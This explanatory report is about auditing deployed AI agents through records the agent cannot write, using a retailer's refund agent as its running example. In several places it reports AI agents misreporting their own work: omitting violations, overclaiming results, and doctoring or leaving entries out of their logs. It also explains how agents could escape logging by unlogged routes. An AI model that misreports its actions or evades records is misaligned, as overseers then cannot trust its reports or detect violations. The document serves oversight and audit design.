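The share of accurate reports varies widely between studies. In the file-review test, the agent either touched every file or disclosed that it had not in 45% of runs. Lei and Lei confirmed six of ten fixes in the named file. After a known violation, 95% of Gemma 4's reports and 93% of gpt-oss's contained no false statement, but a report that omits the violation also counts as containing no false statement. A reviewer estimating how often an agent gives a clean report after a violation should include those omissions.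 These figures are not base rates for an agent that emails customers and issues refunds.

### The records behind these rates

All of these rates also depend on the record that the researchers treated as the truth.

| Study | What they compared reports with | Who wrote it | Misreports it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Log of tool calls | The harness | Omissions, and overclaims where a person checked |
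| Smyth and colleagues | Transcript of tool calls and results | The harness | Omissions and overclaims about which files the agent read |
| Lei and Lei | Code on the live platform | Anyone who can edit that code | Overclaims and wrong attributions |
| Fayyazi and colleagues | Log of the simulated tools | The test environment | Omissions, overclaims and wrong attributions, with some evidence of what the agent knew |
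| Tang and colleagues | Developers' objections | The developers | Mostly overclaims that a developer noticed |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat the tool log as independent of the agent, although the harness writes it. Gaps in such a log can make an agent's reports look less accurate or more accurate than they are. For example, a truthful claim that the tests passed looks like an overclaim if the harness didn't record the test run, and a report that leaves out a file deletion looks complete if the harness didn't record the deletion either.

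This probably matters little for the file-review rates, since those agents used standard tools inside a sealed container. It matters more for the retailer on day 90. Comparing the agent's summary with the harness's log takes little effort and can expose contradictions, but even if they agree, both could be missing the same payouts.

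## Write the renewal question so that records can settle it

A payment ledger or a mail gateway's log is useful only to a reviewer who knows what to look up in it. Before opening either, the reviewer should therefore write a claim that the records can prove or disprove. "The refund agent behaved well" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify which rules matter, which refunds count or what finding would prove it false.

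### The four parts of an auditable claim

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable once it specifies:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records needed to check it, which the reviewer must be able to obtain, and the writer of each
- the decision rule, which fixes the verdict that each possible finding leads to

The idea comes from assurance engagements, in which an accountant checks someone else's statement. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for this work, the accountant asks before accepting the job whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence can be obtained.

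Suppose the reviewer finds 12 refunds for goods that never came back to the warehouse, and only then asks what "the customer has sent them back" means. The reviewer may be tempted to decide that a promise to post the goods was enough, particularly if the agent is popular with staff. If the retailer had settled beforehand that the goods must reach the warehouse, those 12 refunds would be violations.

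Zhao's rule has three verdicts for a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that even one action within its scope violated the policy. It is supported if every such action conformed and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the reviewer names the missing record.

Violations that consist of an absence, such as acting without approval, need extra care. A missing approval record proves a violation only if the log that should contain it is complete for the relevant period. If the log has gaps, the approval may have been given and its record lost.

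### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with an invented case. A firm's document agent can read one folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm says no email leaves the company without a person's approval. In March 2026, the agent emails an attachment to a press address after its chat window logs a user's confirmation.

Zhao turns the firm's statement into the auditable claim that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, each such email must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, or digital fingerprint. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. The authorisation server, which issues these grants, logs them. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries, and the agent keeps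 its own log.

This claim is narrower than the original statement. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. A client who relied on the original might object to both changes, so the operator should publish the two versions together.

In state A, the reviewer has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step, but it lets the agent email any domain even though the task involves a single outside lawyer. This broad permission is worth fixing. However, the configuration doesn't record sent emails, so the reviewer can't determine from it whether the claim about March is true.

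In state B, three records match for one email. The authorisation server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and a matching hash. The agent's log lists the same grant. This email met the policy, but the claim as a whole is unsupported until the reviewer matches every other March delivery to a grant.

State C concerns the email to the press address. The gateway logged the delivery, and the agent's log shows that the agent sent it. The agent's log also contains the confirmation from the chat window, but the authorisation server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant that covers the email. P-7 required a grant, so this one email contradicts the claim about March, even though the user may well have wanted to send it. The records can't show what the user intended or understood.

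In state D, another email has no grant on record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The grant may have been in the lost log, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. Zhao would report the loss separately, as a record-keeping failure.

State E would probably fool a hurried reviewer, because the agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain. That log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it does not log, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email is undecidable until another record, such as an identifier for the program that sent it, shows where it came from.

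### A claim for the refund agent

The retailer can write its renewal claim in the same form. The version number and dates below are illustrative.

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Refund policy, version 4. Each payout is at most $200, and payouts on an order never exceed its price. Before the payout, the warehouse had scanned the returned goods, the carrier had recorded the parcel as lost, or a member of staff had approved that amount for that order. |
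| Actions and period | Every refund that the agent caused the payment processor to pay, 1 July to 28 September 2026 |
| Records and writers | Payout ledger (payment processor), return scans (warehouse), parcel status (carrier), staff approvals (authorisation server). The agent cannot write to any of them. |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if the ledger shows a payout by the agent that broke a limit, or one for which complete records show no return, loss or approval. Supported if the ledger captured every payout by the agent and each one conformed. Otherwise undecidable. |

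Writing the claim this way exposes a gap in the original policy, which required a refund when the goods "never arrived". The carrier can record only what its driver did, so if a thief takes a parcel from the doorstep, the record shows a delivery even though the customer has nothing. The retailer must decide in advance whether the agent may refund such orders. In the version above, the agent needs a staff member's approval to do so.

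The claim also covers only refunds that the agent paid. An agent that refused every difficult request would satisfy the claim, while customers with lost parcels went without their money. If the retailer cares about this, it needs a second claim about refusals, checked partly against customers' emails at the mail gateway.

Some of the grant's other limits are easy to check. The agent may email only people who have written in, so the reviewer can look in the gateway's log for an earlier incoming message from each recipient. But somebody has to read the 9,000 emails, or a sample of them, to judge whether they were accurate or polite. Zhao lists rules that depend on meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information", among the things that cannot be decided from structured records.

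A claim about every refund is strict. One improper $15 payout among 1,800 contradicts it, and the retailer may not want the renewal to depend on that. Zhao's method sets aside the question of how much error matters, but it is easy to add a tolerance, provided that the retailer chooses it in advance. Suppose the claim is that at most 0.5% of the 1,800 payouts, or 9, were improper. Let v be the number of proven violations and u the number of payouts that the records leave unresolved. If the ledger captured every payout, the claim is

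- contradicted if v > 9
- supported if v + u ≤ 9
- undecidable otherwise.

If 4 violations are proven and 3 payouts are unresolved, the records support the claim, because the total cannot exceed 7. If 30 payouts are unresolved instead, the total could be as high as 34, so the records cannot settle the claim.

A renewal may also rest on the claim that the agent is still the one the retailer approved. Over 90 days, developers may have changed the model, the descriptions of its tools or the point at which it asks for approval. Zhao would check this claim against the version identifiers for all three in the agent's run records. Without them, the reviewer can't tell which version of the agent produced the 1,800 refunds.

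Test scores need similar care. Zhao's example is CatchBench, a benchmark by the same research group for methods that detect agents with more privileges than their task needs. It contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A set of rules based on security guidance scores 0.654 overall on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Flagging every configuration scores 0.601. By source, the rules' score ranges from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two of the six sources they do slightly worse than flagging everything. On one source, a method that looks only at the order of the tools in each configuration scores 1.000, which reflects how its makers built that data set. If an operator offers a score as grounds for renewal, the reviewer should ask which version of the agent it describes, how it varies by source, and how a trivial method would have scored.

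### Why support needs a record that the agent does not write

Zhao also proves that some records can never support a claim, however clean they look. The proofs treat the agent and the team that runs it as one audited party, which writes its own log. They assume that this party may leave actions out of the log but never adds an action that did not happen. They also assume that independent writers, such as the payment processor, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter their records. Finally, they assume that when such a writer logs an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

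In these proofs, a world is one possible history of the period, including the records it left. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

In a hypothetical World 1, the refund agent issues 1,780 refunds, all of them due, and logs them all. In World 2, it issues the same 1,780 plus 20 improper ones, which it leaves out of its log. The claim that every refund was due is true only in World 1, but the two logs are identical, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

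Zhao's lemma generalises this argument. If a sound rule reads the same records in two possible worlds, and the claim is true in one but false in the other, it returns "undecidable" in both. Any clean log is consistent with a history in which the agent also took an improper action and didn't log it. A sound rule that reads only the audited party's records can therefore never return "supported".

Disproving the claim takes much less evidence than proving it. Suppose the payment processor's ledger shows that the agent refunded $150 on an order, the carrier recorded a normal delivery, and the complete logs of returns and approvals contain nothing for that order before the refund. Under the assumptions, these records establish that the refund was improper, so the claim is false whatever any missing records contain.

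The lemma shows only that an agent's log can't by itself settle the claim with certainty. A reviewer also deals in probabilities, and one of the two worlds may be more likely than the other even when the claim is undecidable. As the earlier likelihood ratios showed, a clean self-report can still be evidence of good conduct, even if it is weak.

The same argument gives three conditions that the evidence must meet before it can support a claim about an agent.

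Evidence has coverage if it rules out improper actions that nobody recorded. The usual way to achieve this is to have something other than the agent keep a second record of every relevant action, then check that each entry in either record has a match in the other. This works only if the agent cannot take a relevant action without it appearing in the second record. For example, a payment processor's ledger does not cover refunds that the agent can issue as store credit through another system.

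If the policy requires a person's approval, the independent record must also show which action they approved. Suppose an employee approves a $60 refund on order 4471, and the server logs only "refund approved". The agent could then pay $160, and the approval log would be the same as if it had paid $60.

One technical remedy is to issue a credential for a single transaction. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF, the internet standards body, describes "transaction tokens" that stop working if somebody changes the amount. People don't have to approve each refund separately, and if they did, they might click through without reading. P-7 shows that one approval can cover a batch, as long as it lists what is in the batch.

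Completeness beyond integrity requires a log to be complete as well as unaltered. In World 2, the log's hash chain is unbroken even though 20 refunds are missing. An outside party could hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of the chain's latest fingerprint. The checkpoint would expose a later attempt to rewrite the log, but it would not reveal refunds that were never logged.

All three conditions are necessary, but Zhao does not claim that they are sufficient. No one has shown how well the method works in practice. Zhao has proposed but not run a test in which researchers plant known violations in complete records, delete some of the records, and measure how often reviewers reach the right verdict and how long they take.

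### If the second writer errs or the agent invents entries

Real warehouses lose parcels and forget to scan them, so the assumption that independent writers are accurate is too generous. Suppose that all 1,800 refunds were for returned goods, and that the warehouse fails to scan 1 return in 1,000. Even if the agent made no mistakes, the reviewer should expect 1.8 refunds without a matching return. The chance of at least one is

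1 − 0.999^1800 ≈ 83%.

If one exception is enough to contradict the claim, a perfect agent would therefore usually fail. The remedy is to check each apparent violation against another record before accepting it. For a missing return scan, the carrier's tracking data would show whether the customer had posted the goods. If so, the record of returns was incomplete and the exception does not count.

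Random errors are much less likely to produce false support. If the agent issued one improper refund, and the warehouse wrongly records a return for 1 order in 1,000, the chance that this error hides the refund is 0.1%. The chance that independent errors hide five improper refunds is negligible. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the warehouse scans the label on every parcel without opening it, a customer who sends back an empty box gets a return record every time. The reviewer should ask what kinds of mistake the second writer makes, as well as how many.

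The assumption that an agent never invents an action is also doubtful. The reported log-doctoring at Hugging Face suggests that some agents try to change their records, and an unintentional fault can also make a record false. For example, the refund agent may log a $150 refund for goods the customer kept when the processor had rejected the payment. The log alone would seem to prove a violation, even though no money left the account.

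An agent that can invent entries as well as omit them has more ways to produce a clean log, so its records still can't support the claim. They are also weaker evidence against the claim, because a reviewer can no longer treat an entry as proof that the agent acted. In state C of the email case, the agent's entry was the link between the agent and the press email. Without that link, the gateway's records would show only that the email came from an account that a person might also have used, and the verdict would be undecidable, as in state E. The gateway can prevent this by recording which program sent each email.

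Relying on logged approvals also assumes that the account's holder gave them. If staff share a password, or the agent can use a browser where somebody is already signed in, the server may log an approval that no person gave. Kasselman and colleagues recommend phishing-resistant sign-in methods such as passkeys. They also suggest sending the request to the person's phone, so that the approval doesn't pass through the agent. The server's log is then better evidence that a person approved the refund, although it still can't show that they read the details.

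### What laws and draft standards require

Current rules deal mostly with whether logs exist. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, but as Zhao points out, it does not specify which records settle a particular claim. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing these systems be able to understand their limitations and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A log of clicked confirmations does not show that overseers can do either.

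These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards that companies need were late. According to Zhao, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit particular duties for Annex I products where other EU law gives equal protection. Customer refunds probably fall outside both annexes, so the retailer may never have a duty under Article 12 for this agent.

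The IETF draft goes into more detail about the contents of a record. It requires tamper-evident audit logs with at least seven kinds of information:

- the agent's verified identity
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource it wants to use
- the action it requests and whether the system allowed it
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
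- any later withdrawal of access, with the cause

For the refund agent, such an entry might show that the agent asked the payment tool to issue a refund at 14:02 and that the system allowed it. The order number and amount are not on the list, so the retailer has to add them itself. Without them, a $20 refund the customer was owed and an unwarranted $200 refund could leave entries that differ only in time and identifier. The lemma therefore applies to the minimum record even if an independent system writes it.

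The draft is firmer about approvals. A confirmation in the agent's own interface does not count as authorisation, and the operator must tie it to a grant from the authorisation server. But it leaves each operator to set the policy and the criteria for compliance. The IETF working group on workload identity had adopted the draft by September 2026, and Kasselman and colleagues list a new version that replaces the July text. Zhao's *AI Identity Management System* quotes the same provisions from that version. The draft is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

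The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, fills part of the gap. According to Zhao, it recommends that operators log the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. For refunds, these would be the order, amount and payee.

Two drafts from NIST, the US standards agency, are relevant to other parts of a renewal. AI 300-1, from July 2026, provides templates for documenting models and data sets but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no set field for the version of an approval step or a spending rule. AI 200-2, from August, covers evaluation and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, were close to completion in September, but Zhao had not been able to read either.

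Other proposals to the IETF come closer to naming a record keeper other than the agent. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user, the agent and each outside service keep separate records. The service records the request it receives, not the agent's account of that request. The paper also proposes a dated record of every change to the agent's permissions. If the retailer raised the refund limit from $100 to $200 on day 30, the reviewer would need this record to see that a $150 refund on day 20 was over the limit.

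A log that the agent cannot write may still lack the records needed to answer the renewal question. In *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol*, Hood (2026) proposes a log that the platform governing the agent signs, so the agent can't forge it. The five types of event it must accept are the creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation of an agent's identity. Such a log could prove that the refund agent existed throughout the 90 days and never lost its status, yet contain no refunds. Hood also reads Article 12 as requiring cryptographic proof of a record's origin, which goes well beyond a duty to allow automatic recording.

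Zhao suggests that future guidance recommend that operators name a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely compare its record with the agent's. Until a rule requires this, a retailer could meet its logging duties and still reach day 90 with a claim that its records can't settle.

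## Collect records that the agent cannot write

Before the grant begins, the retailer has to choose which systems other than the agent will keep records, because a reviewer on day 90 can't recover a record that no system kept. Even logs that exist can be hard to recover. Brian Kuan, a developer quoted in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, notes that Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the logs of the July attack.

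### Where a second writer can sit

Several systems around the harness handle part of each refund, from the model that requests it to the processor that pays it. Any of them can keep a record, but each record covers only part of what happened.

| Second writer | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider | The prompts it received and the model's replies, including requests to use tools | Whether the harness ran the tool, and whether money moved |
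| A proxy between the harness and the model | The same traffic, in a copy that the operator holds | The same, plus any traffic that goes around the proxy |
| The operating system | The programs that ran, the files that changed and each program's exit code | What the programs' output said, and what happened in other companies' systems |
| A tool or mail gateway | Each request or email that passes through it, with the amount or recipient | Anything that took another route and, for refunds, whether the processor paid |
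| The authorisation server | Permissions and approvals, with their time and scope | Whether the agent went on to act |
| The receiving system, such as the payment processor | The payout itself | The agent's reasons, requests that never arrived, and who was using a shared account |

The payment processor's ledger is the most important record for checking the claim that the agent issued no improper refunds, because it is the only one of these records that shows money moving. For emails, the most important record is the mail gateway's. If an agent mainly changes files on the retailer's own computers, it is the operating system's log.

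Records closer to the model are more useful for explaining a refund. If the ledger shows an improper $150 refund, the proxy's copy of the model's request shows whether the request was for $150 or a faulty tool changed the amount from $50.

Records kept by a second writer can also have gaps. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a test framework that logs each run and also takes a snapshot of the agent's environment before and after it. The retailer can similarly check the refund ledger against the change in the balance of the account that funds refunds. If the ledger lists refunds of $480,000, but the account fell by $482,000 and had no other transactions, then $2,000 left the account by a route that the ledger does not cover.

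### What makes a record independent

Whatever writes the outside record needs credentials that the agent does not have. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox with an outside ledger of their agents' actions for *Hearsay*, the preprint behind Zhao's figures on 28 planted errors. At first, the harness could reach the database account that the outside recorder used. That account could not change existing rows, but the harness could have used it to add new ones in the recorder's name. None of the harnesses did this, and the researchers gave each writer its own account in later runs.

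The agent also needs an account that no employee or other program uses, so that the ledger shows which refunds it issued.

The agent must also be unable to bypass the recorder. Dai and colleagues confined their later runs to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The retailer could keep the payment processor's password in the gateway, where the agent can't read it, and then test that a refund sent directly from the agent's environment fails. It should also look for other ways the agent can give customers money, such as issuing gift cards.

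Someone outside the team that runs the agent should control the separate system that records its actions. If the agent's developers also administer the gateway, they can switch off its logging, perhaps by accident during an update. In Zhao's email case, the identity team exports the authorisation server's log and the IT department exports the gateway's log.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work differently, with developers building logs of tool calls, parameters and outcomes, and the organisations that deploy the agents protecting those logs against tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them keeps the records consistent. This should produce more detailed logs, but if one team at the retailer does all of it, that team is still the only one writing the records.

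### What a reader can learn from the harness's log

Operators are unlikely to get an independent record from the agent software itself. Dai and colleagues audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework writes the log itself and, in one case, also computes the checksum that protects it. The other thirteen keep no such log.

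A language model did this audit and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. People checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The sample leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, so a retailer should still ask its own supplier.

Dai and colleagues tested whether careful reading of a log can substitute for a second record. They ran five coding harnesses on fourteen tasks, with a limit of seven minutes per run. They then copied 115 of the resulting logs and changed each copy by removing an entry, rewriting one or adding a false one. Readers saw either the original or the altered copy, together with the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes.

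| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude was the best of these readers at telling altered logs from unaltered ones. A flag from Claude raised the odds that a log had been altered about ninefold, but the absence of a flag lowered them by only a little under half, because Claude missed 51% of the altered logs. Gemini caught more altered logs, mainly because it flagged more logs of both kinds.

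These rates apply to careful alterations. The researchers revised their method five times, until a Claude model that saw both copies side by side could no longer pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. A clumsier change, such as a duplicate entry with the same timestamp, would be easier to spot.

The logs still helped the models identify the software fault. They named it correctly in 74–91% of runs when they had the log, and in at most 17% when they had only the final code. But they classed 87–96% of the passages they cited as resting on more than the agent's own words, when the true share was 41–69%. Even the true share is generous, since it counts tool output that the harness had recorded. If the retailer asks a language model to audit its agent's transcripts, it shouldn't rely on the model to judge how well the transcripts support the model's findings.

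The researchers planted the 28 errors in a further test by making a harness called aider write a false log during the run itself. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a claim that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The log's hash chain exposed none of these errors.

When the researchers asked Claude directly whether each of these logs was faithful, it rejected all 14 logs with the added claim. It rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful logs from the same harness, so it could hardly tell a log with an omission from a complete one.

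### How well a second record exposes errors

Dai and colleagues' ledger recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, as well as the programs and file changes on the computer. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's log in both directions to find omissions, additions and rewrites. Each log format needed 15–26 lines of matching rules and a short list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

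| Test | False or altered logs reported | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harness writes falsely during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| New runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, exemptions partly written afterwards | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| New runs with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The figure of 1 false alarm in 115 unaltered logs makes the method look better than it first performed, because it relies on exemptions that the researchers added later. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the software flagged 37 of the 115 logs (32%). Most of these alarms had one harmless cause. The harness never sends a run's last tool output back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic doesn't contain it. The researchers had initially exempted this output for one log format and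 later extended the exemption to two others.

The runs with GPT-5.5 are better evidence because the researchers could no longer adjust the rules. To check that the rules weren't too loose to flag anything, they also had the software compare 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a different run, and it flagged every one. An operator who sets up a comparison like this will probably get many false alarms at first and few after learning how the harness normally behaves.

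Each exemption also allows some alterations to go undetected. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 runs changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a final tool output, which the rules exempted.

The zero in the GPT-5.5 runs counts only entries that the software wrongly reported as additions or rewrites. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered logs as incomplete. All 15 came from SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It also dropped calls that contained an argument it didn't accept. The logs lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%), across 19 of 28 runs.

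Nobody had tampered with these logs, and at least 35 of the 37 calls never ran because the harness refused them. The gaps matter little for reviewing what the agent did, but a reviewer could miss an attempt to issue a forbidden refund. Such gaps were uncommon in other harnesses. Across 365 unaltered logs, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

They also gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to slip one false entry into each of 100 logs. The software caught all 65 entries that contained new text. It missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log, because it checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. After the first 50 attempts, they wrote a stricter version that generally let each ledger entry match only one log entry. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but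 wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness. The retailer needs the same rule for refunds, or one payout could match two log entries.

A ledger of model traffic can also be wrong if the harness gives the model the same false information that it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues built a program that changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the log, so the traffic record also contained the false result. The operating system's record exposed the change because it included the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. This check detected the change in all 11 runs where a failing result was altered, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

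All these tests used short coding tasks in one research group's sandbox. Matching refunds should be easier than matching free text, since refunds have numbers and amounts, but nobody has measured whether it is.

### Reconciling 12,000 refunds

Suppose the retailer has grown, and that in a later 90-day grant the payment processor lists 12,000 refunds from the agent's account. The agent's log lists 11,988. To reconcile them, the reviewer would:

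1. Get the ledger directly from the processor, and put both records in the same time zone.
2. Pair the entries by an identifier that both records contain, such as the refund number the processor returns. Order number and amount are not enough, because one order can have two genuine $20 refunds.
3. Check that the order, amount and payee agree within each pair.
4. List the entries in either record that have no partner.
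5. Look for an explanation of each unpaired entry in a third record, such as the gateway's log.

The difference between the totals gives only the minimum number of problems. Whatever the records contain,

unpaired ledger entries − unpaired log entries = 12,000 − 11,988 = 12.

If the log has 5 entries for refunds that the processor never paid, the ledger has 17 payouts that the log lacks. In the simplest case, all 11,988 log entries find a partner and 12 payouts are left over. They could have quite different explanations:

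| Possible explanation of an unpaired payout | Field that would settle it |
|---|---|
| The agent requested the refund just before the period began, so the entry is in the previous log | Times of the request and the payout, with time zones |
| The refund tool timed out and sent the same request twice | A request number that stays the same on every retry |
| The processor split one refund between a card and a gift card | The original refund's number, on both payouts |
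| The processor returned the money itself after the customer disputed the charge | A code for who started the payout |
| An employee used the agent's account | The signed-in user and the program that sent the request |
| The harness crashed after sending the request but before logging it | The agent's run number in the gateway's log |
| The agent reached the processor by a route that the harness does not log | The sending program and network address in the processor's record, with no matching entry at the gateway |

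The retailer has to make sure these fields exist before the grant begins. If the processor doesn't record which program sent a request, a reviewer can't add that information on day 90.

Suppose the fields explain 10 of the 12 payouts. Five belong to requests made the night before the period began. The renewal claim still covers them because it goes by payout date, so the reviewer checks them like any other refund. Three came from retries that paid customers a second time. If the first payout covered the full price of the order, the second broke the policy, even though the model made only one refund request. An employee issued two more, which the claim doesn't cover because it is only about the agent. The last two have no program identifier, so they remain unresolved.

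The twelve payouts are worth investigating, even though they are only 0.1% of the total and, at $200 each, could come to no more than $2,400. Any refund that somebody hid from the log would be among them, and a reviewer who sampled refunds only from the agent's log would never see it. Payouts are also easier to explain while people still remember them, so it helps to reconcile the records every week, which would leave the retailer about one to investigate at a time.

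A refund that appears in both records may still be improper, so the reviewer has to check it against the other records named in the renewal claim.

### Hash chains, signatures and outside witnesses

Reconciliation is only useful if nobody has changed the records since the events they describe. Kuan's halo-record, an open-source package, addresses this for the agent's log. It sits inside the agent and writes a line for every tool call, model call, data access and approval. The lines form a hash chain, in which the hash of entry n is

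hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ),

where H is the function that produces the fingerprint. Anyone with the file can check the chain, without a key or an account.

Anyone who can rewrite a whole hash-chained log can also recompute its hashes. Help Net Security gives the example of deleting one day's embarrassing entries and sealing the chain again, which leaves the file consistent. A digital signature prevents this only if the person rewriting the log lacks the signing key, and a harness that signs its own log has the key. The project's page, *halo-record*, describes the package as "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit", which is true only if the vendor also uses an outside witness.

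The witness is an outside party that holds checkpoints of the chain, each giving the number of entries and the latest hash. Suppose its checkpoint shows 4,000 entries at midnight on Monday and 4,150 at midnight on Tuesday. If the retailer then deletes Tuesday's 150 entries, it can't produce a chain that matches the second checkpoint. The retailer can still rewrite anything it has logged since the latest checkpoint, so hourly checkpoints give better protection than daily ones. The witness doesn't need to see the customers' data.

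A witness that the retailer runs itself would reassure the retailer but not its customers. This argument seems right, although Kuan has a commercial interest in it because he hopes to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service.

These measures don't make a log complete. The last column of the table applies only if the refund passes through the second writer and the second writer records the relevant field.

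| Problem | Hash chain alone exposes it | Chain with an outside witness exposes it | Second writer's record exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits an old entry and leaves the hashes alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody edits an old entry and recomputes the hashes | No | Yes, if a checkpoint already covers the entry | Yes |
| Somebody deletes the latest entries | No | Yes, if a checkpoint already covers them | Yes |
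| The harness never logs a refund | No | No | Yes |
| The harness logs a refund that never happened | No | No | Yes |

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system for the records that software sends out about its own operation. The system numbers and signs batches of records, chains them together and sends checkpoints to a separate witness. A reader who requests part of the log also gets a label that marks it as complete, truncated, tampered with or containing a gap. The prototype detected all 500 changes that the researchers made to stored records.

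"Complete" here means that no accepted record has gone missing. He and Yu exclude stolen keys, compromised machines and events that the software never passed to the recorder. If the refund agent's harness failed to pass 12 payouts to the recorder, the log could still count as "complete".

Hash chains and witnesses are more useful on the second writer's record, which has better coverage. Dai and colleagues hash-chained their outside ledger and had a public service timestamp its latest entry.

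### Blind spots and costs

An exit code shows whether a program reported success but not what it did. If a faulty refund tool pays $200 instead of $20 and then finishes normally, it returns the same exit code as it would for a correct refund. To catch the error, the retailer needs the amount recorded by the payment gateway or processor.

An operator who controls the second writer can also change the record it keeps. In Dai and colleagues' sandbox, the operator's database account could remove the protections and delete the ledger. The only check on the operator was the model provider's copy of the traffic. For the 84 main runs with GPT-5.5, the provider returned copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched the ledger's copy exactly. For the two harnesses added later, it returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls.

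The researchers fetched the 708 copies within 24 hours, so the retailer shouldn't assume that a provider will still have them on day 90. Refunds are easier to check because the payment processor is a separate company that keeps its own records. Someone who distrusts the retailer itself, such as a regulator, may need an outside auditor to collect the records.

Cost is a common objection to keeping more records. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) consider a bank whose agents check the identity and credit history of new clients. They argue that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical, and that much of the data is held by companies that don't share it.

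Logging one refund agent costs little. Loading logs into AWS's CloudWatch service costs $0.50 per gigabyte, according to He and Yu. If each of the 12,000 refunds involves 500 kilobytes of model traffic, loading all 6 gigabytes costs $3. Loading a 2-kilobyte entry for each refund would cost about a cent in total. A large company that produces 10 terabytes of logs a day would pay $5,000 a day at the same rate, plus $50 each time it searched one day's logs.

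A second record adds less to these costs than one might expect. In the 84 main runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues' ledger needed to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the harness's logs. Their software stored 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the software kept every version. The proxy typically delayed a model call by about a millisecond. Staff time is probably the larger expense, since a person has to investigate the alarms.

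Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily and recording less detail elsewhere. They point to network security, where companies may log only one in every 1,000 packets. Sampling like this is reasonable for bulky data such as model traffic, but not for payouts. At that rate, the retailer would have records of about 12 of its 12,000 refunds and couldn't tell whether the agent had logged the rest. It should record a few fields for every refund and sample only the more detailed data.

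Recording only a few fields also helps protect privacy. A proxy that copies all model traffic stores every customer's email a second time, including any medical or financial details in it. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs and limit who can read them and for how long. For refunds, the order number, amount, payee, times and sending program would be enough for most of the reconciliation.

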